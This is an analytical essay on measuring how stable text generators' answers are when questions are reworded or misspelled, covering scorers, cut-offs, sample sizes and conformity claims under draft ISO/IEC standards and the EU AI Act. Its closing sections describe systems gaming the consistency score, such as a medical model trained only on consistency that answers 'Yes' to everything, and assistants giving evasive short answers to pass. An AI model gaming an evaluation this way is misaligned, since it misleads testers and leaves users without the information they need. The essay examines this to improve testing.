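The question labellers are asked also matters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, asked them whether an altered text was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and scored these answers 1, 0.5 and 0. The average for 100 film reviews was 0.91. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The samples were different, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar just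 because they differ by only a few words.

An average score can also hide whether the judges found texts dissimilar or ambiguous. A score of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the texts were dissimilar or that 18% were ambiguous. Unclear pairs should therefore be kept separate and counted once as equivalent and once as changed. If the labellers agree that 50 of 1,000 pairs changed and can't agree on another 40, the true failure rate is between 5% and 9%, depending on the definition of equivalence, and changing the cut-off can't narrow that range.

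## From scored pairs to a robustness figure

Suppose a tester asks two text generators, X and Y, the same four questions, rewords each question five times, and scores the 20 output pairs from each generator. X mostly repeats its baseline answers almost word for word, but twice it gives the opposite answer. Y's wording varies, but its meaning stays the same. The scores are invented but typical of an embedding scorer.

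| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 18 pairs at 0.97, 2 reversals at 0.90 | 20 pairs at 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Pairs that pass a cut-off of 0.93 | 90% | 100% |
| Questions with at least one failure | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

X has the higher average despite the two reversals. In a set of 1,000 pairs, ten such reversals would lower the average by only 0.0007. They count as failures in the pass rate only if they score below the cut-off, and reversed answers often don't.

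### The worst answer to each question

The last row of the table is a worst-case figure, which counts a question as failed if any of its variants fails. It suits applications where a single bad answer does serious harm, but it depends on how many variants the tester uses. If each variant fails independently with a probability of 2%, about 10% of questions fail with five variants and 33% with twenty. False alarms add up in the same way. With ten variants per question, a scorer that wrongly flags 10% of unchanged pairs would fail 65% of perfectly stable questions.

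*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) avoided scorer error on the outputs by using multiple-choice questions and comparing the chosen letters. The study tested 16 open language models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on 200 medical questions, each with up to ten rewordings. On DiagnosisQA, one of the two question sets, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B changed its answer for an average of 7% of a question's rewordings. But for 20% of the questions, at least one change of wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

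If the changes had been spread at random over about nine rewordings per question, nearly half of the questions would have had at least one change. The actual share was lower partly because changes tend to cluster on certain questions, and partly because the worst-case measure ignores a switch from one wrong option to another.

### Summarising several answers at once

The tester can also compare every answer to a question with every other answer, instead of comparing each variant only with the baseline. For example, there might be a baseline answer and four variants, with four of the five texts agreeing and one differing.

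| Summary | One variant differs | The baseline differs |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that match the baseline | 75% | 0% |
| Answers in the largest group | 80% | 80% |
| Matching pairs among all ten | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy of the groups, in bits | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A comparison with the baseline gives a very poor result if the original question happens to produce the one answer that differs from the rest. The other three summaries treat the original question as one wording among five, which makes sense when users phrase their questions in many ways and no wording has special status. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses the share of answers in the largest group, under the name "consistency ratio".

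Raj and colleagues compared several measures of consistency with human judgment in 2023. They had eight language models answer reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had three volunteers label pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent. Entropy correlated most strongly with the human labels, at 0.83. The average of pairwise entailment scores reached 0.73, a paraphrase detector 0.55, and ROUGE, which is based on shared words, 0.26.

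Part of entropy's lead may come from the scorer. To group answers for entropy, Raj and colleagues asked a general language model whether two answers matched, but they used an NLI model for the entailment score, so the comparison changes both the scorer and the formula. It is also hard to set a limit on entropy, because a shop can't work out from a value of 0.72 bits how many customers get a different answer.

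A plain average of similarities is even harder to interpret. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, took 1,000 factual questions and had three language models reword them in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They averaged the cosine similarity between the answers to each question, using a multilingual encoder and no cut-off. Most of the 11 models they tested scored between 0.40 and 0.60, where a perfect match would be 1.

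Campese and Lauriola also counted how many of the nine rewordings of a question each Qwen3 model answered correctly. A stable model should get all nine right or all nine wrong. By this count, Vietnamese was among the three least stable languages for the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters. By average cosine, it was the most stable of the six languages, at 0.551 against 0.550 for English. The cosine figures come from only three of the nine rewordings, which may explain part of the disagreement. The encoder may also give Vietnamese answers higher scores in general. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese grammar allows less variation in wording, but that would raise the cosine whether or not the facts stayed the same.

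Romanou and colleagues summarise their robustness benchmark as a share of variance. They mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0) and split the variance of these marks into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(mean mark of each question) + mean of (variance of marks within each question).

The first part is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard, and the second is large when rewording a question changes whether the answer is right. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total, and it reached about half for some models.

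This share is useful for separating hard questions from fragile ones, but it isn't a failure rate. Suppose a system answers 99 questions correctly in all ten wordings and one more question correctly in nine of its ten. It makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, yet its brittleness is 90%, because almost all of the tiny variance comes from that one question.

### When the form of the answer changes

Rewording a prompt can break the software that reads the answer, even when the facts stay the same. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested five compact language models on PARACONSIST, a benchmark of 150 prompts with five reworded versions of each. Some prompts asked for only a label or a single choice. With randomness turned off, the models answered many rewordings of these prompts in conversational prose.

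Only about 22% of the answers to the reworded versions contained the correct label anywhere in the text. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% or so as outside the set of permitted answers. But that figure covers every answer without the correct label, so it may include some that gave a permitted but wrong label.

Their overall score combines agreement between answers, sentence-embedding similarity and stability of length, so it may not show which part failed. If one answer is "positive" and another is "This review is clearly positive", an equivalence scorer should pass the pair. A program that expects one word will reject the second answer, though a customer reading a chat window would hardly notice the difference. It seems better to report format changes separately and count them as failures only where another program depends on the format. The tester also has to make sure that the reworded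 prompt still asks for only the label.

### Did the question keep its meaning?

Perturbations that change the question add failures that aren't the text generator's fault, so the tester has to check the prompts before counting.

Alkaeed and colleagues used NLI models to check reworded questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 2,000 rewordings, for instance by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three NLI models compared each rewording with the original in both directions, and a rewording passed if at least two gave an entailment probability of 0.85 or more each way, with little sign of contradiction. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the 1,776 rewordings that passed, and 1,761 remained.

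The clinician accepted 99% of the rewordings that passed the NLI filter, so few harmful ones got through. But the clinician did not review the 224 that the filter rejected. Some of these were probably faithful but used unusual language, which might be particularly likely to confuse the systems under test. Leaving them out could make the systems look more robust than they are.

Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and perturbed prompts, excluding paraphrases. By itself, this is weak evidence that the perturbations preserved meaning, because Cao's encoders scored a headline and its negation about as high, and an average hides individual prompts whose meaning changed.

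The other checks are more informative. In one, GPT-5 judged whether a reader could still work out the original correct answer to 2,400 questions after a program had added typos, dropped small words, or merged or split words. It found five failures, some caused by damage to phrases such as "greater than". Three people labelled smaller samples of the same kinds of altered questions and agreed with GPT-5 in 94.0% of cases. About 98% of people's ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 on a five-point quality scale.

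GPT-5 may have missed most of the problems that people found, even though the two agreed in 94.0% of cases. GPT-5 found a problem in 0.2% of the questions. If the human sample was similar, 6% disagreement means that people found a problem in roughly 6% of cases. A text generator would pass a robustness test with a failure limit of 2% at the first rate and fail it at the second.

The quality of automatic paraphrases also varies greatly. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted between 33.4% and 92.1% of paraphrases, depending on the type of paraphrase and the language model that wrote it. The annotators also rejected unnatural wording, such as saying that people "lingered behind" after a party, so the low figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of those paraphrases changed the meaning. Campese and Lauriola found about 95% of 300 rewordings equivalent, but checked only two of their six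 languages, English and Italian.

Reviewers should check the questions without seeing the answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a failure by finding fault with the question. When they reject a question, the tester should remove its output pair whether the pair passed or failed.

### Separate figures for separate perturbations

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level change, such as extra spaces, lowered its average accuracy by 6.49 percentage points, while the most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered it by 0.38. Among the medical rewordings, reframing the question was one of the most disruptive and expanding abbreviations one of the mildest. A single figure for all perturbations therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind are included.

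Suppose a generator fails on 6% of typos and 1% of rewordings. With equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate is 3.5%. If nine out of ten perturbations are typos, it is 5.5%. The tester can report the rate for each kind separately, or combine them, weighted by how often real users make each kind of change.

Good results on familiar perturbations may not carry over to new ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) examined a training method that rewards a model for similar output across different wordings of a prompt. On Llama models, the method gave more consistent output on the validation prompts than any other method compared, but it lost this advantage on unseen wordings and tasks. A developer who trains on the tester's list of perturbations could get the same misleading improvement.

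The figure also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main tests on compressed models, which store each number in 4 bits. When they ran LLaMA 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the average share of changed answers on DiagnosisQA fell from 7% to 3%, and the share of questions that flipped between right and wrong fell from 20% to 12%. Without compression, some other models hardly changed, and one became less stable on one question set.

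### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the scorer becomes an error in the consistency score. If the tester knows the scorer's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *a* from labelled pairs, part of this error can be removed. Let *r* be the true failure rate and *f* the share of pairs that the scorer flags. Flags come from changed pairs that the scorer detects and unchanged pairs that it gets wrong:

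f = r·d + (1 − r)·a.

Solving for *r* gives

r = (f − a) / (d − a).

The scorer flagged 13.5% of the earlier set of 1,000 pairs. Its detection rate was 80% and its false-alarm rate was 10%, so the corrected failure rate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%, which matches the 50 pairs that really changed.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A rate of 10% measured on 950 unchanged pairs has a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. The corrected failure rate would be 7.6% with a false-alarm rate of 8%, but 2.2% with a rate of 12%. If the scorer flags fewer pairs than false alarms alone would produce, the formula gives a negative failure rate. Chance can cause this when failures are rare, but a clearly negative result suggests that the labelled pairs don't resemble the real ones.

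A more serious problem arises when the scorer detects some changes better than others. Suppose it detects 95% of denials but only 20% of wrong numbers. If four-fifths of the changed pairs in the labelled set are denials and the rest are wrong numbers, the overall detection rate is 80%. In the real test, the text generator might mostly get numbers wrong. If that reverses the proportions, the detection rate falls to 35%.

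With a true failure rate of 5% and false alarms on 10% of unchanged pairs, the scorer now flags 11.25% of all pairs. A tester who still uses 80% in the formula gets a failure rate of 1.8%. The system would appear to meet a limit of 2%, although its true failure rate is two and a half times that limit.

Measuring detection separately for negations, numbers, conditions and omissions shows where the scorer is weak, but not how common each type of error is in the real output. To estimate that, people have to read a random sample of the pairs, including those the scorer passed. If the scorer flags wrong numbers no more often than it flags equivalent pairs, the tester cannot work out from the flags how common wrong numbers are, and needs a separate check for them.

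### How many pairs are enough?

Even with a perfect scorer, a test covers only a sample of the questions users might ask. Suppose the failure limit is 2% and the tester wants 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. By the reasoning used earlier to check a cut-off, 0.98ⁿ must be below 5% for *n* independent pairs, so 149 pairs without a failure are enough.

A scorer that detects 80% of changes and never raises a false alarm would flag only 1.6% of pairs at the same failure rate. The tester then needs 0.984ⁿ to be below 5%, which takes 186 pairs without a flag. A scorer with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 19 of 186 unchanged pairs, so zero flags is an unrealistic target. People can read the flagged pairs and dismiss the false alarms. If they make no mistakes and find no real change, the calculation for 186 pairs still holds.

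Good systems will often fail a test this small. A generator with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 149 pairs without a failure only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure requires 236 pairs, assuming a perfect scorer. The tester must choose the number of pairs and allowed failures before seeing the results, because adding pairs until the system passes would make the stated confidence false.

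*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) shows how little a small test can establish. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways, with and without extended reasoning. Every configuration gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten scenarios. The paper reports 95% intervals of roughly ±20 percentage points. By the same calculation as for the 149 pairs, even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

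All these numbers are calculated on the assumption that pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent, because a system with low confidence in its answer may change that answer for several of the rewordings. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* therefore uses generalised estimating equations, a statistical method that accounts for such groups of related answers.

In the medical results, the share of changed answers for LLaMA 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across questions. With that much variation, the 878 rewordings estimate the average about as precisely as 250 independent pairs would. A tester who wants 149 independent pairs can use 149 different questions with one perturbation each. More variants per question help find fragile questions, but they improve the precision of the overall rate less than more questions would.

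### Changes that happen without a perturbation

The failure rate among repeated answers to the unaltered question is a baseline for the main figure. If 6% of perturbed pairs and 4% of repeated pairs fail, the perturbation accounts for about two percentage points. Customers still experience the full 6%, so both figures belong in the results.

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation they measured may be random, and they treat their estimate of the variation due to wording as an upper bound. Raj and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 35.5 out of 100 for pairwise entailment across reworded questions, and 67 when they kept the question fixed and changed only the temperature. About half of the shortfall from 100 therefore appeared without any rewording, although the comparison is rough because the temperature settings differed.

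### Agreement on a wrong answer

A system that always refuses, or always gives the same wrong deadline, can get a perfect robustness score.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how training can produce such a system. The researchers trained a model that answers questions about medical images, and rewarded it only for giving the same answer to paraphrased questions. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "Yes".

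Raj and colleagues found a milder case with a prompting method that showed a model several of its earlier answers and asked it to choose the best. With this method, text-davinci-003 became much more consistent, and its entailment score across reworded questions rose from 35.5 to 84.4. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.1 to 41.0 by ROUGE and from 43.9 to 45.5 by BLEURT.

Measures based on correctness can reward the same behaviour, because a question that a model gets wrong in every wording counts as stable. On MedQA, the harder of the two medical question sets, the least stable model by the worst-case measure was also the most accurate. Qwen 3 Biomedical answered 72% of the original questions correctly, and its answers to 37% of questions flipped between right and wrong. The general model Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 29% correctly, when guessing among the five options would give 20%, but its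 answers flipped on only 15% of questions.

Accuracy and consistency often rise together. Across the 11 models in the multilingual study, their correlation was 0.39 for all languages combined and 0.64 for English. But the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was more accurate than the 80-billion-parameter one (41.3% against 35.1%) and less consistent, with a lower average similarity between its answers (0.461 against 0.491).

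A tester who knows the correct answers can separate the two properties with a four-cell table. These figures are for an invented test of 200 questions with one perturbation each.

| | Variant has the same meaning | Variant has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline answer right | 150 | 6 |
| Baseline answer wrong | 34 | 10 |

The failure rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%, and the baseline accuracy is 78%. The 34 pairs that repeat a wrong answer count as passes, although both answers would mislead a customer. The ten pairs in which a wrong answer changed count as failures, but in some of them the misspelled question may have produced the right answer.

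## Whether the scores can support a claim of conformity

Suppose the company that built the shop's assistant tests 500 output pairs and finds nine failures, a rate of 1.8%. It wants to write in the product documentation that the assistant meets a robustness standard with a failure limit of 2%. This is a conformity claim, and it needs more support than a failure rate because customers and auditors may rely on it without repeating the test.

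A claim of conformity has to name a property specific enough that the assistant either has it or doesn't. "Robust" is too vague, but anyone with the output pairs can check whether the assistant gives the same decision, deadline and conditions when a question contains a typo.

The measurement has to be valid, meaning it tracks the property it is meant to measure, and repeatable, meaning another tester following the same instructions gets about the same result. A scorer can have one quality without the other. An embedding scorer with fixed settings gives the pair "accept" and "refuse" the same score every time, but that score is too high. A language model used as a judge may give more accurate verdicts, but they may change between runs. If the company stores the output pairs, an auditor can rescore them to see how much the scorer itself varies.

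The company also has to set the limit before the test. If it chooses 2% after seeing a failure rate of 1.8%, the assistant could not have failed. Finally, the company has to report the uncertainty in the result. Even with a perfect scorer, nine failures in 500 pairs give a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3.4%, so the true failure rate could easily be above the limit.

### Where a score enters the draft standard

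The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The draft dates from December 2025. By June 2026 ISO/IEC listed the vote on it as closed, but the final wording may still differ from the draft. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

ISO/IEC defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Under a literal reading, any paraphrased output fails. But the clause "Specification of expected behaviour" covers how much an output may change, so a tester can specify that only the decision, the deadline and the conditions must be invariant.

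Sensitivity, in the draft, is the ability to produce outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the input varies. A semantic score fits this definition directly. Around each baseline answer *b*, the scorer *s* and the cut-off *t* mark out the neighbourhood

N(b) = {v : s(b, v) ≥ t},

which contains every variant answer that would pass. A tester who applies a cut-off to a graded score is therefore testing sensitivity, even if the report uses the word "stability". The difference matters to a customer. With an embedding scorer, N(b) can contain both the paraphrase A and the denial B, so an assistant could stay inside the neighbourhood while reversing its answers.

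A semantic score can enter three of the draft's methods.

| Clause of the draft | What the tester measures | What the semantic score does | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation" | Share of test instances that fail | Decides whether a pair fails | Largest failure rate |
| "Robustness assessment based on performance drops" | Performance with and without the perturbation | Measures performance against correct answers | Largest drop |
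| "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering" | Probability that the system violates a robustness property | Decides what counts as a violation | Critical probability |

Targeted assessment is the same procedure as the five-step test. One example in the draft is to swap neighbouring characters at random and observe "whether the output changes". A classifier's output has changed if the two labels differ, but for a text generator the result depends on what counts as a change.

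The draft requires the tester to set the failure limit before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and good practice, and to justify it in the documentation. It has no comparable rule for the cut-off that determines whether a single pair fails. The closest it comes is an example about sentiment analysis, in which adding a positive phrase should not lower the confidence in a positive label by "more than a certain threshold", but the example doesn't explain how to choose that threshold.

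This gap lets a company choose the cut-off after seeing its results. A year before the test, it could set a failure limit of 2%, then find nine failures at a cut-off of 0.80 and 24 at 0.85. It could then pass by choosing 0.80, without changing the failure limit. A strict auditor could object that the organisation has to document its robustness metrics at the start of the project, and that the cut-off is part of the metric. That seems the better reading, but the text doesn't require it. The draft explicitly requires testers to describe any tool or algorithm that selects, generates or transforms test data, which includes the program that adds the typos. It has no equally explicit requirement for the program that scores the answers.

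The rule for passing doesn't account for uncertainty either. A system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the limit, so one with nine failures in 500 pairs would pass. A company that wants 95% confidence has to add that condition itself.

The performance-drop route compares how well the system does its task under normal and perturbed conditions. Here the semantic score would measure each answer's similarity to a correct reference answer instead of to the baseline. Averaging these similarities can hide errors. If a reversed answer lowers BERTScore by 0.02, an assistant that reverses one answer in five lowers its average by only 0.004, which is within a permitted drop of 0.01. Marking each answer right or wrong first would show a drop of up to 20 percentage points, but it would again require a cut-off.

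ISO/IEC restricts two further methods to comparisons between models and advises against using them as absolute assessments. These methods analyse the separability of the data and the curvature of the network's output space. The same restriction should arguably apply to average similarity scores, because they are more suitable for ranking systems than for certifying a single system.

### A proof would need an exact definition

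Part 2 of the same series (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. According to ISO, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The analyst models all the system's possible behaviours, defines the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For an image classifier, the requirement might be that the label stays "car" however any single pixel is changed, which is either true or false for a given network and image.

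A similar requirement for the returns assistant would be that no permitted typo changes the meaning of the answer. Nobody has a general mathematical definition of a change in meaning, so the analyst would have to use *s*(*b*, *v*) ≥ *t* instead. A proof would then guarantee that the score never falls below the cut-off, but the answers could still reverse if the scorer misses reversals.

For a very small case, a tester can come close to a proof by trying every variant. The customer's question, "Can I return an opened item after two weeks?", allows 25 different swaps of neighbouring letters within a word. If the assistant always gives the same output for the same input, a person can read all 25 variant answers and determine without a scorer whether any differs in meaning from the original answer. The result covers only one question, one swap at a time and one version of the assistant.

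ISO/IEC notes in the draft of Part 3 that some statistical methods don't need a detailed specification of the expected response, because the data can express it implicitly. This makes them usable for free text. But the labels and the cut-off then define "same meaning", and someone who reads only the conformity claim can't see that definition.

### Standards for language systems and the EU AI Act

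The robustness draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282, which is itself a draft, for metrics on language tasks. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published a bilingual version in September 2026. The Finnish comment period runs until 4 November, according to SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026). DIN's contents list has sections on embedding-based metrics, learned metrics, human evaluation and question answering, and includes BERTScore among the automatic metrics for generated sequences.

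ISO/IEC 23282 covers the quality of a system's results. A tester might one day cite it to support using BERTScore to compare answers with correct references. The robustness test instead compares a variant answer with the system's own baseline, which may be wrong, and then fails individual pairs. This use of the score needs its own justification.

The closest match by subject is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a planned technical specification for systems that answer text prompts with text. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which people or models try to provoke harmful output. It leaves out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, so the finished specification will probably not contain a cut-off. In June 2026, ISO listed the project at an early stage, with a working group's draft.

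European committees are also writing a series on trustworthy AI, prEN 18229, and catalogues disagree about which part covers robustness. A Serbian listing, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness". One page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same title but an abstract about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg overview from July, lists Parts 1 to 3 as logging, transparency and human oversight. A newer DIN page lists robustness as Part 5, with a project start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. The committee probably moved robustness out of Part 2, and some catalogues kept the old title. If so, the series has no current text on robustness for a company to conform to.

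These European standards matter because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk, but a text generator that helps to assess job applicants could be. The article sets no numerical level. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. A standard can provide the missing detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products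 that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026). Following an ISO draft does not create this presumption.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) doubt that general standards will be specific enough. They point out that a provider has to define both the "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that should stay stable) and the "robustness to what" (the perturbations). Both depend on the use case, the data and the model. They therefore propose adding domain-specific standards beneath the general ones, with a shared repository of methods and benchmarks that providers can add to. They expect ISO/IEC 24029-3 to help, but think one document is unlikely to cover such varied contexts.

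### The argument from scored pairs to conformity

A company that bases a conformity claim on semantic scores relies on an argument with five premises, in addition to the measured result.

1. The original and perturbed inputs ask the same thing.
2. Robustness, for this system, means that the answers to such inputs have the same meaning.
3. The scorer tracks sameness of meaning.
4. The cut-off is valid for this use.
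5. The tested pairs represent the domain in which people will use the system.

The share of failing pairs is below the limit, so the system conforms.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 59% chance that all five were.

The inputs may not be equivalent, because wording carries information. A question full of misspellings may come from a child or someone who is learning English, and a good assistant might answer it in simpler words. That answer would still pass the test as long as the facts are the same. Rewordings cause more trouble. If a program replaces "opened item" with "used item", a different shop policy may apply, and the assistant would be right to change its answer. Reviewers can remove such questions before anyone sees the answers. They should not rely only on the NLI model that will later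 score the answers, because a model that treats "opened" and "used" as synonyms would accept the question and then mark the correct answer as a failure.

Equating robustness with equal meaning conflicts with the draft's general definition, which is about maintaining performance. An equivalence test would pass an assistant that repeats a wrong deadline and fail one that recommends different but equally good restaurants. The company can answer this objection by claiming only stability, limiting the test to questions with one correct answer, and reporting accuracy separately. The company also has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. ISO/IEC allows a system to achieve robustness by organisational means, such as detecting a problem and handing control to an operator. Forwarding an unreadable question to an employee could therefore count as the expected behaviour, but the bare refusal in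 variant G leaves the customer without an answer.

The premise about the scorer is the hardest to defend. Scorers are weak at detecting errors in negations and numbers, which are among the most harmful, and a pair with a missed error looks like evidence of robustness. A company can add checks for contradictions and quantities, plant errors of each kind, and publish the detection rates. This makes the premise reasonable for the kinds of error it planted, but gives little assurance about kinds nobody thought to plant, such as an assistant quoting another shop's policy. Reading a random sample of the passed pairs will reveal such an error only if it is fairly common.

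Even a good scorer needs a cut-off, and one chosen using labelled pairs from one set of answers may be wrong for another. It is best to choose the cut-off using pairs from the same domain as the test, and to record it and the failure limit beforehand. The company can also report the failure rate at nearby cut-offs. If the assistant passes at 0.80 and fails at 0.82, a reader can see that the verdict depends on a fine distinction that the labels may not support.

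An unrepresentative sample can hide failures even when every verdict is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test questions are about gift cards. If ten of them fail, along with five of the other 950, the overall failure rate is 1.5% and the assistant meets a 2% limit, although it fails on a fifth of the gift-card questions. The draft's clause "Verification and validation" addresses this by requiring testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. They must also consider perturbations separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations. This takes far more test pairs, because a small region needs about as many as a large one for the same confidence. Tests made before the launch can't anticipate what customers will ask a year later, so the draft also requires regular tests on new, representative data.

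Even if the company defends all five premises, it has met only the part of the draft on targeted assessment. Other clauses require it to document the domain, justify its choice of data and assess the system in operation. The "Deployment" clause covers changes in numerical precision, which can matter a lot, as the compressed medical models showed. The company could reasonably state that it applied the targeted assessment method, naming the edition of the draft. To claim conformity with the whole document, it would need evidence on the other clauses. Conformity with Article 15 would require a separate argument that 2% is an appropriate level for this use.

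### Broad and narrow claims

Most of these objections lose force when the claim states its conditions. The figures in this comparison are invented.

| | Broad claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The assistant is robust. | A typo changes the decision, deadline or conditions for fewer than 2% of questions. |
| Domain | Not stated | English questions about returns, drawn at random from the shop's 2026 chat logs |
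| Perturbation | Not stated | One swap of neighbouring letters per question |
| System | Not stated | Version 4.1, without randomness |
| Scorer and cut-off | Not stated | A named NLI model and version, with a cut-off of 0.90 fixed before the test |
| Scorer's errors | Not stated | Detected 40 of 50 labelled changes; people read every flagged pair |
| Result | Passed | 4 confirmed changes in 600 pairs |

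The broad claim is nearly impossible to assess. If robustness means maintaining performance "under any circumstances", as in the draft's general definition, a single bad answer refutes the claim. If it means something weaker, the reader has to guess what that is.

The narrow claim gives readers enough information to find a fault in it, which the broad claim does not. With 4 confirmed changes in 600 pairs, the 95% upper limit for changes that the scorer would detect is about 1.5%. The scorer detected 40 of 50 labelled changes, or 80%, so the limit for all changes is about 1.9%, just below the 2% in the claim. But 40 out of 50 is also compatible with a detection rate of 67%, which would raise the limit to 2.3%. The company should have labelled more changed pairs before promising 2%.

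Narrow claims can also mislead, because a company can choose the conditions that suit its system. If its assistant handles typos well but rewordings badly, a claim about typos is true but gives customers a false impression. The draft offers some protection by requiring testers to specify the perturbations with regard to the intended domain of use. A company can go further and list the perturbations it left out. If an online shop's list includes rewording, readers will know that the claim covers only a small part of what customers do, since customers reword their questions all the time.

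A reader may also remember "tested for robustness" and forget the conditions. This is less likely if the main sentence names the perturbation, as in "robust to single-letter typos in questions about returns".

### When the scorer changes

A conformity claim can go out of date even if the text generator hasn't changed. The draft requires testers to reuse the original thresholds when they monitor a system in operation, so that they can see any decline. This works only if a given score still means what it meant when the thresholds were set. The clause "Re-evaluation" requires testers to document how the network and its domain have changed, but it doesn't mention changes to the scorer.

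Updating the scorer can greatly change the share of pairs it flags. In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs, the scorer flagged 13.5%, mostly because of its 10% false-alarm rate. A version that detects just as many changes but has a 4% false-alarm rate would flag only 7.8%. If the company has promised that the scorer will flag fewer than 10% of pairs, updating the scorer would fulfill that promise without any change to the assistant.

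Updating the judge model can also hide failures. The results of Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a tester who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept a cut-off of 90 would go from catching most negated sentences in long passages to missing nearly all of them. This could happen without the tester's knowledge if another company hosts the judge and changes the model without changing its name.

Testers can prevent most of this by storing the scorer's model file, software version, settings and, for a language model, the exact instructions. They have less control over a hosted judge, since its provider can withdraw it, but they can keep a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and score them again before every test. If the detection rate or false-alarm rate changes by more than chance would explain, the old cut-off no longer applies, and testers have to choose a new one, run both scorers on the same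 stored output pairs, and issue a new claim.

Even if the scorer stays fixed, it may make different mistakes when a later version of the assistant writes longer answers or deals with new products, so error rates measured on the old answers may no longer apply. The claim must therefore specify the versions of both the text generator and the scorer, and lapse when either changes until someone has checked the labelled pairs again.

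### Tuning a system to the score

Developers who know which scorer will judge their system can raise its score by making its answers more stable or by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Training the system on the score can raise it in either way.

An assistant can improve its score by giving shorter answers. If it replies "Yes." to both the original and the misspelled question, each answer entails the other and the pair passes even the strict two-way test. The customer no longer learns the deadline, but the failure rate falls because answers that omit the deadline can't give conflicting ones. The medical image model that answered "Yes" to everything was an extreme case. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions would not reveal the missing deadline, so the tester also needs to check whether each answer contains the points a customer needs.

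Choosing among versions can produce a false pass even if none of them was trained on the score. Suppose every version of the assistant has a true failure rate of 3%, and the limit is 2%. A single version has about a 7% chance of passing, which requires nine failures or fewer in 500 pairs. If the developers test 20 versions and the results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one passes. They could release that version in the honest belief that their last change had worked.

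ISO/IEC recommends keeping test sets independent in meaning from the training data, as far as is practical. This protects against memorised questions but not against a generator that has adapted to the scorer. A second scorer of a different kind, which the developers don't use, gives better protection. If the developers tune with embeddings and the auditor tests with an NLI model and a quantity check, the generator has had less opportunity to adapt to the auditor's scorer, though the two scorers may share some weaknesses. People should also read a sample of the answers, since they can notice if the generator has become evasive.

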